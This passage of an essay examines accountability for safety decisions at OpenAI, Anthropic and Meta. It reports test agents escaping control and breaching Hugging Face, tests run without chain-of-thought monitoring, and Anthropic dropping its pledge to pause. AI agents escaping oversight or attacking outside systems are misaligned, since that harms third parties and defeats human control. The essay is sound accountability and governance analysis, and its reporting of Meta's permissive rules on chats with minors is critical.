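| 5–6 July | Repair and rebuild Artifactory | A role: incident responders |
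| 7 July | Approve the restart | Nobody, only "OpenAI" |
| No date | Test without chain-of-thought monitoring | Nobody |
| 19 July | Stop the ExploitGym runs | A role: incident responders |

None of these decisions is linked to a named person. Staff who did the hands-on work are at least identified by role, but those who could approve or overrule decisions are mostly missing. Outsiders looking for someone to blame would therefore find the on-call responder of 27 June more easily than the person who approved the restart, who probably had more authority and certainly had more evidence of danger.

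### What the investigators agreed not to examine

The outside investigators put their names on their work. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the models, the test and what the agents did. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the discovery of the breach. Wijk and colleagues could describe these terms publicly, but OpenAI could remove other non-public information from their report. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent. It probably is one for understanding the agents, since they read unredacted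 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but it could not have established who approved the restart.

METR has called for broader investigations after such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes questions about which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. An investigator could answer them all without learning who had decided to go ahead.

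OpenAI judges its staff slightly more harshly in its post than in its technical report. The post says early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, which concedes a fault, while the report says only that they "could have". The company also promises clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left this unclear. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

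It is not publicly known whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard of the earlier escapes before July.

### Two employees and an answer about speed

OpenAI's reports describe signals that staff missed or misread, but a New York Times investigation in September found that top executives had also received warnings. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the breach with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full article, which DT Next also carried, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

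The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. The article does not name the executives who responded or make clear whether the reporters saw their response in writing.

It does cite unnamed employees who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This does not show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails, approved the restart or knew about the advice of 27 June. But if the employees are right, the Preparedness Framework is a poor guide to who decides during testing. It gives the chief executive or his designee the final say over a release, while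 other executives apparently settled the earlier security questions.

The emails also support the view that executives knew the monitors were missing and decided to leave the gap in place to keep to a schedule. They do not prove it, because the article does not specify which tests the employees had in mind. If nobody noticed the gap, OpenAI failed to give someone the job of looking for it.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. The statements in the article do not address the two emails directly. The New York Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

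There is better evidence of how one executive, Stuckey, received a different warning. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. According to copies of messages the reporters saw, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Patrick Wardle, an analyst who helped report another flaw in September, said his team's report stalled in the official channel until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. Many people with a warning would not know whom to contact.

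### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

State officials began demanding records in August. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI and that other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Preserving them matters because internal messages from 27 June and 7 July may be the only evidence of who decided what.

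The US Senate inquiry began on 9 September, when Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent Altman a letter (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Hawley asked 16 questions (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026).

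The senators' letter to Altman follows Bovens's second strategy, which is to call the person at the top to account. The senators can question him without first working out who did what. But if Altman was not closely involved in security, he would have to get many of the answers from colleagues, and the senators would learn those colleagues' names only if he volunteered them or had to give them in answer to a later question. A senator's letter does not by itself oblige anyone to answer.

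California's lawsuit of 16 November carries more force, but it too targets the organisation. The state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Khaleej Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*). Such a culture may well have contributed, but somebody still had to tell two employees that the schedule came first. Pusateri responded that OpenAI had investigated extensively and openly, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

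The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, according to Inc. Russia. Its complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. A lawsuit can also reveal the names of people involved, because each side can usually demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial.

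OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other groups study its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

### Whether an incident report should name people

The best argument for leaving names out comes from aviation. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. Investigators therefore learn about errors that nobody would otherwise admit. Similarly, if OpenAI had published the name of the on-call staff member who gave the advice of 27 June, the next responder might avoid writing advice down, and investigators would lose the kind of record that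 let outsiders criticise the decision.

Companies face a similar incentive. OpenAI published several facts that make it look bad, and Not For Private Gain soon cited the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July as signs that the company could have avoided the breach. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. This affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is useful, but it also shows that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle with it.

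A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, can compel companies to hand over evidence. The commenter thought legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory above a certain level of severity. That would remove much of the worry about discouraging companies from inviting scrutiny, because they could no longer avoid it by declining.

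The argument against leaving people unnamed is that nobody then answers for putting speed ahead of caution. Aviation's protections are mainly for honest mistakes. They do not cover crimes, and a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule can still be penalised. On the published facts, the on-call advice looks like an honest misjudgement. But an executive who is told that the monitoring is inadequate and replies that the tests must go faster has made a deliberate trade-off, and there is little reason to think that keeping that executive anonymous would make future tests safer.

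A report that leaves out names can still identify people by role. NTSB reports typically refer to "the captain" or "the first officer" and set out what each knew and did, while the regulator knows who they are and can suspend a licence. OpenAI could have described the restart of 7 July the same way, giving the approver's position, the evidence that person had seen and any objections. The on-call responder could have stayed anonymous to the public, and the board would still have known whom to question.

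## Anthropic: a designated safety officer and the 2026 rewrite of its rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of applying its safety rules. These rules are set out in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

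### What the officer decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. In addition, the officer proposes changes to the policy and makes "judgment calls" on how to interpret it. One person therefore helps set the rules, approve models under them and enforce them, which leaves few colleagues in a position to refuse.

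The safety officer shares the most important decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Its own experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and an outsider can't tell from the text whether the officer's approval is a real sign-off that the officer can withhold even if Amodei objects.

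The policy does not name the officer either. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another founder and the chief science officer, took over around the time of the October 2024 update, according to AI Productivity. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce a successor, so an appointment from 2024 is weak evidence of who approves models at the end of 2026. McCandlish said in November 2026 that he was leading much of the company's safety work, but that does not mean he holds the post.

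### The board and the Trust

Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, they send it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. The company set up the Trust with the power to choose a majority of its directors, so that people without a financial stake would have some control over the company.

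The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after it has been made. However, both must approve the Risk Report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model is that other developers' models already create similar dangers, so its own adds relatively little. The trustees then have a veto, and their names would belong in any decision record. But whether the argument plays a "major" role is a question of interpretation, and such questions go to the officer.

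Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

### Reporting a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

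This procedure is more specific than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about warnings that reach executives. Under it, someone would have had to write down the complaint that two OpenAI employees made about monitoring, and the answer they got. But Anthropic has to tell the board promptly only if it finds a report substantiated and material to safety, and it "may" tell the public.

Anthropic has admitted some breaches without an outside investigation. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that neither lapse had made its models significantly more dangerous.

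### May 2025: the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The policy used to rely on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which added filters against requests for help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as a control group with ordinary internet access. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the threshold. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, so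 it activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

The wording of the rule made this outcome likely. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Staff who wanted the lighter safeguards therefore had to show that the model was safe enough, and any doubt favoured the stricter ones. In the earlier example of the hacking test with a passing mark of 20, a score of 18 decided the result regardless of any doubt.

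The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the officer, who were then Amodei and Kaplan. Kaplan explained the decision in an interview with *Time*. An outsider can therefore find the rule, much of the evidence, the date and the two people responsible for the result, which is more than OpenAI has provided for any release discussed so far.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under the control of a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but the company still activated a standard that it had relaxed the week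 before, and the change needed the board's approval.

### February 2026: the end of the pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

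Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the most dangerous abilities, the recommendations are much stricter than the plans, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps two narrower commitments to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions.

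Anthropic's published reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, and if a careful one stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The careful developer also loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

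If Anthropic had paused and competitors had taken its place, it might have lost influence under the old pledge without making anyone safer. But a pledge can also put pressure on competitors and regulators, and it does this best if the company can't drop it when the race gets close. The new commitments are weakest in a close race, because Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and its duty to delay ends when it no longer believes it has one.

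GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, worried that other developers would now weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a longer list of complaints about Anthropic. Calvin also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on models it uses internally. Amodei replied to him at length, citing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its delay of a model called Mythos and its support for export controls. These decisions are evidence of how Anthropic's leaders behave, but they don't restore a commitment that would bind those leaders or their successors when they would rather not delay.

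In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. It has since used that freedom. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic made this decision itself, under Amodei's name, whereas the government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5. He could presumably shorten the 14-day wait without breaking the policy, since version 3.4 does not mention it.

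### Answering for a change of rule

Policy changes follow a different route from releases. The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Amodei and whoever was the officer at the time therefore formally proposed version 3.0, and the directors at the time adopted it. Anthropic published its reasons and keeps a dated log of every version. The log does not record votes, dissents or the trustees' advice.

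Suppose the safety officer had approved a model in 2025 after finding that it needed safeguards the company did not have. An employee could have reported a breach of the rules, and an investigator could have checked the decision against the written text. If the officer approved a similar model a year later, after the rewrite, the same employee might have no breach to report. The people who changed the rule would have made the approval easier to defend, even if they knew nothing about the model.

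Anthropic's internal checks mostly cover how the rules are applied. Staff report noncompliance with the current policy, and an outside review, commissioned about once a year, covers whether the company followed its main procedures. Judging whether a change to the rules was wise is left to the board. The Trust can put pressure on directors because it helps choose them, but its formal rights are weaker when the rules change. It can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on what competitors are doing, yet the board only has to consult it before rewriting the rule that gives it this veto.

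### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. A full outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so significantly redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

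A reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers can publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct as long as they reveal no confidential information.

METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed the sections on automated research in both Risk Reports published in 2026. For the February report, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which covered changes that Anthropic expected to make to the report,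 so readers can compare the two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, finding it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a second study found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated to about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the increase.

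The threshold for highly capable models includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the study, concluded from reading it that Anthropic had crossed this threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable, but the estimate is uncertain enough that someone could reasonably disagree.

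Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. The threshold now clearly excludes cases in which AI tools speed up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. This change does not explain the disagreement, because METR measured a rise in the overall rate of progress. The officer helped propose the new definition and, within weeks, had to help judge whether the company's models met it.

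Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". McCandlish publicly took responsibility for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help competitors accelerate too. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

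Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written summary. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must now get outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on those models.

### Evaluators inside the company

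On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the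 chemical and biological chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed expertise and independence among the qualities the company looks for in an evaluator. These are hard to combine in such a small field, as Thompson found with his proposed overseers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

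The second objection seems more serious. Friendships may soften a report, but Anthropic can expel METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. METR's best protection is probably publicity, since Anthropic would have to explain an expulsion, but that protection is weaker when the public can't see the evidence.

Paying the evaluators creates a similar difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting company, to provide evaluators, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic added that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." Evaluators can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic still decides whether to release it.

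Few of these documents identify individuals. The policy refers to the officer, chief executive, directors and trustees only by their positions, and it does not require Risk Reports to name who wrote or approved them. METR lists only itself as author in the suggested citations for its two November publications, whereas the three investigators of the Hugging Face breach signed their report. McCandlish chose to speak in defence of Anthropic's redactions, so that defence can be traced to a named person.

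### Five other developers

Other large developers identify their decision-makers less precisely than Anthropic does. The table covers frameworks that four of them published in 2025, and later editions may differ.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Person, post or committee |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Committee |
| Meta | A leadership team | Committee, without named members |
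| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Post, possibly several holders |
| xAI | Not stated, although the company intends to assign an owner to each major risk | Unspecified |

Amazon's framework from the same year doesn't name an individual either. Microsoft's wording is the easiest to trace, since an outsider can at least ask which executives run its AI governance, but the right to delegate creates the same uncertainty as at OpenAI. xAI's risk owners resemble the threshold owner that the company in the earlier example lacked, but a person can own a risk without having the authority to refuse a release.

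Naming a decision-maker is only one part of a good framework. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The best framework earned only about a third of the available points, and the weakest earned less than a tenth.

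A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%, considerably higher than any of their actual scores. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not state the level of AI ability at which they would pause development. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

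## Meta: the chatbot content rules and the staff who approved them

AI developers also write rules for everyday conversations, such as how a chatbot may respond when a teenager flirts with it. Meta kept its rules in an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which is separate from its framework for severe risks. Reuters obtained the document and described it in August 2025, in an article that Global News also published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

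### How a rulebook shapes a chatbot

Companies usually train chatbots partly on human judgements. A contractor might read two possible answers to the same message, check the rules for that kind of request, and mark one answer acceptable and the other unacceptable. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the acceptable one. Staff can also test a finished chatbot by counting how many of its answers break the rules.

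Meta's document told staff and contractors which behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. It therefore worked as a safety standard, and anyone who wrote a line in it could influence many conversations without seeing them. The entries were very specific. One suggested answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

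Outsiders rarely see such documents. Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep this one confidential understandable but frustrating, because such rulebooks are some of the best documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Meta declined to give Reuters the updated version, so outsiders couldn't check the corrections.

### The passages on minors

The passages that caused the outcry allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to compliment a child's looks. They did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".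 Those policies prohibit content that sexualises children, and Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

In a longer statement to Fox News, Meta said there were also hundreds of examples and notes, "separate from the policies", from teams working through hypothetical cases. By this account, the policy was sound and someone annotated it badly. That could matter a great deal for the approvers, who may have approved the policy before anyone added the examples. It matters less for how the chatbots behave, because a contractor who finds an example marked acceptable will probably follow it, even if a general prohibition appears elsewhere in the 200 pages.

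There are two reasons to doubt that this was a simple slip. The limit at age 13 suggests that somebody thought about where to set it. Senator Markey's office also pointed out that the document repeatedly included hypothetical conversations with children, although Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms.

Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about, including one that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it itself. When a chatbot writes the material, Meta cannot point to a user who wrote it, and the people who marked such answers acceptable are about as close as anyone comes to being its author.

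### Three departments and one job title

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the rules. Reuters named none of them. The title "chief ethicist" is the most useful clue, since presumably only one person held that post at a time, while "legal staff" could mean one manager or a dozen people. To identify the chief ethicist, an outsider would still need to know when the rules were approved.

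The article names one Meta employee, Stone, who spoke for the company. Nothing in it suggests that he approved the rules. He said the conversations should never have been allowed but did not say who allowed them, and nobody in the article takes personal responsibility.

It is also unclear whether the approvals were real sign-offs, because some departments may only have been able to comment. The approvers had more than 200 pages to get through and may not have read the passages on minors.

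### The Senate asks who approved the rules

Senator Josh Hawley, who later questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 15 August. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he announced an investigation by his subcommittee and wrote, "We intend to learn who approved these policies". He demanded, by 19 September, every draft and marked-up version of the rules, safety reviews, and any material on the risks that staff had prepared for senior leaders. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to Dawn.

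Under a heading about the identities of individuals, Hawley asked only for the decision trail for "removing or revising" the rules. Meta could have met that request by naming whoever deleted the passages in August, without naming anyone who had approved them. The drafts were probably a better way to get the names, because a version history can show who added a passage and whether the departments gave their approval before or after it was added. That would also test Meta's claim that the examples were separate from the policies.

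In a letter of 19 August, Senator Schatz's office (2025) came closer to asking for names. It asked Meta "which individuals or teams needed to sign off" on the policies for users under 18. Because of the words "or teams", Meta could answer with the departments that Reuters had already listed.

Zuckerberg declined to testify at a September hearing, as Senator Josh Hawley's office noted in *ICYMI*. Hawley then sent further document requests to Meta and four other companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The best available account of Meta's response is a blog post by the company BABL AI, *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* (2025), which reports that Meta had supplied some material by November but senators called the responses incomplete. It is unclear whether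 Meta handed over the drafts.

### What New Mexico's lawsuit brought out

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. Internal Meta documents from the case became public in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), they showed that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, after safety staff warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions.

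This is a news agency's reading of documents selected by one side in the lawsuit. The most direct evidence is a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, which the broadcaster DZRH quoted when it carried the Reuters story. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". The second remark is only about adults, and the summary seems to be someone else's account of his views. Still, it links Zuckerberg to a preference for looser rules on a particular date, and it implies that somebody had proposed stricter ones.

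Messages between two employees in March 2024 are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg. The employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that minors could use. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one of them as having "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", against resistance from the leaders of the generative AI team. The two employees may have learned of Zuckerberg's decision only through those leaders, and managers can claim that the chief executive has decided just to end an argument. A record of his own instruction would be stronger evidence.

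Stone replied that even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romantic purposes. His reply and the state's documents can both be accurate, because a chief executive can forbid explicit conversations with minors and still allow romantic ones without parental controls. The Content Risk Standards also allowed romantic but not explicit conversations with minors. These reports don't show that Zuckerberg approved or read the Standards, but staff who knew he wanted fewer restrictions may have been slower to object to a permissive passage.

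The trial also revealed some of Meta's internal test results, which Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, cited in court. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that in these tests the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. Testers often try to provoke failures, so the figure may be a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But anyone at Meta who received the results could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, so it is important to know who they were.

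### The verdict and the judge's order

On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the jury counted 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million.

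A second phase, without a jury, ended on 6 August. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, as Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. For five years, Meta must also prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Until this ruling, unnamed Meta staff set the rule on such interactions in New Mexico.

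Meta said it would appeal both decisions and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers. Torrez said the company had shown no willingness to accept responsibility, according to KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

Both decisions are against the company. The original suit also named Zuckerberg, according to Cox Media Group's *Jury orders Meta to pay $375 million over child safety violations* (2026), but Meta Platforms is the only defendant in the caption of New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The verdict was about what Meta told consumers and how it treated children, so it did not establish who made the chatbot decisions. The January documents are still evidence about Zuckerberg's part in those decisions, but the verdict is not a finding against him.

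Zuckerberg had declined to testify before Hawley's subcommittee, but he answered questions under oath for this case in a video deposition. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) quotes the deposition on whether Meta's products are addictive, but not on chatbots.

Later in August, Meta agreed to settle a federal case that other states had brought over its platforms' effects on children. It would pay up to $17 billion over ten years and take on an independent auditor with the right to speak to the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the states' allegations. The agreement needed a federal court's approval and covers 47 states but not New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. New Mexico's $25 billion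 penalty against Meta in October came from a separate privacy case, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026).

### Whether three approvals are better than one

Critics of joint approval argue that it leads each department to rely on the others. A lawyer might read the rules for legal risk and expect the ethicist to object to anything indecent, while the ethicist assumes the lawyers have already checked every passage about minors. A bad passage can then be approved even if nobody is especially careless.

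The usual defence of having several departments approve the rules is that they notice different errors, since an engineer may not know consumer law and a lawyer may not know how literally contractors take an example.

Some made-up numbers help to compare the two arguments. Suppose a reviewer who knows they are working alone catches a bad passage 60% of the time. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each relaxes and catches it only 20% of the time, all three miss it about 51% of the time, which is worse than the single reviewer's 40%. The three do better than the single reviewer as long as each catches it more than about 26% of the time, so joint review can still help when each reviewer is much less careful. It is much more vulnerable to shared blind spots, because if all three reviewers skip the examples, the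 extra two add nothing.

Several departments at Meta approved the rules, and the company removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them. The case supports the critics, but it is a single known failure, and outsiders can't tell how many bad passages the same reviewers caught. If someone added the examples after the approvals, the mistake was failing to send a late change back to the reviewers, as with the engineer's filter in the earlier example, rather than a failure of joint review.

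The critics' claim about responsibility is weaker than their claim about care. If every department had to agree, any one could have stopped the rules by refusing. Under Thompson's test, every approver would then be a cause of the result, and adding more approvers would not reduce anyone's share of the responsibility. An approver who says "I relied on the others" is pleading ignorance, which is a poor excuse for someone who should have known that the others were relying on them too. This reasoning assumes that each department had a veto and that someone can identify the approvers, and the public record on Meta doesn't establish either.

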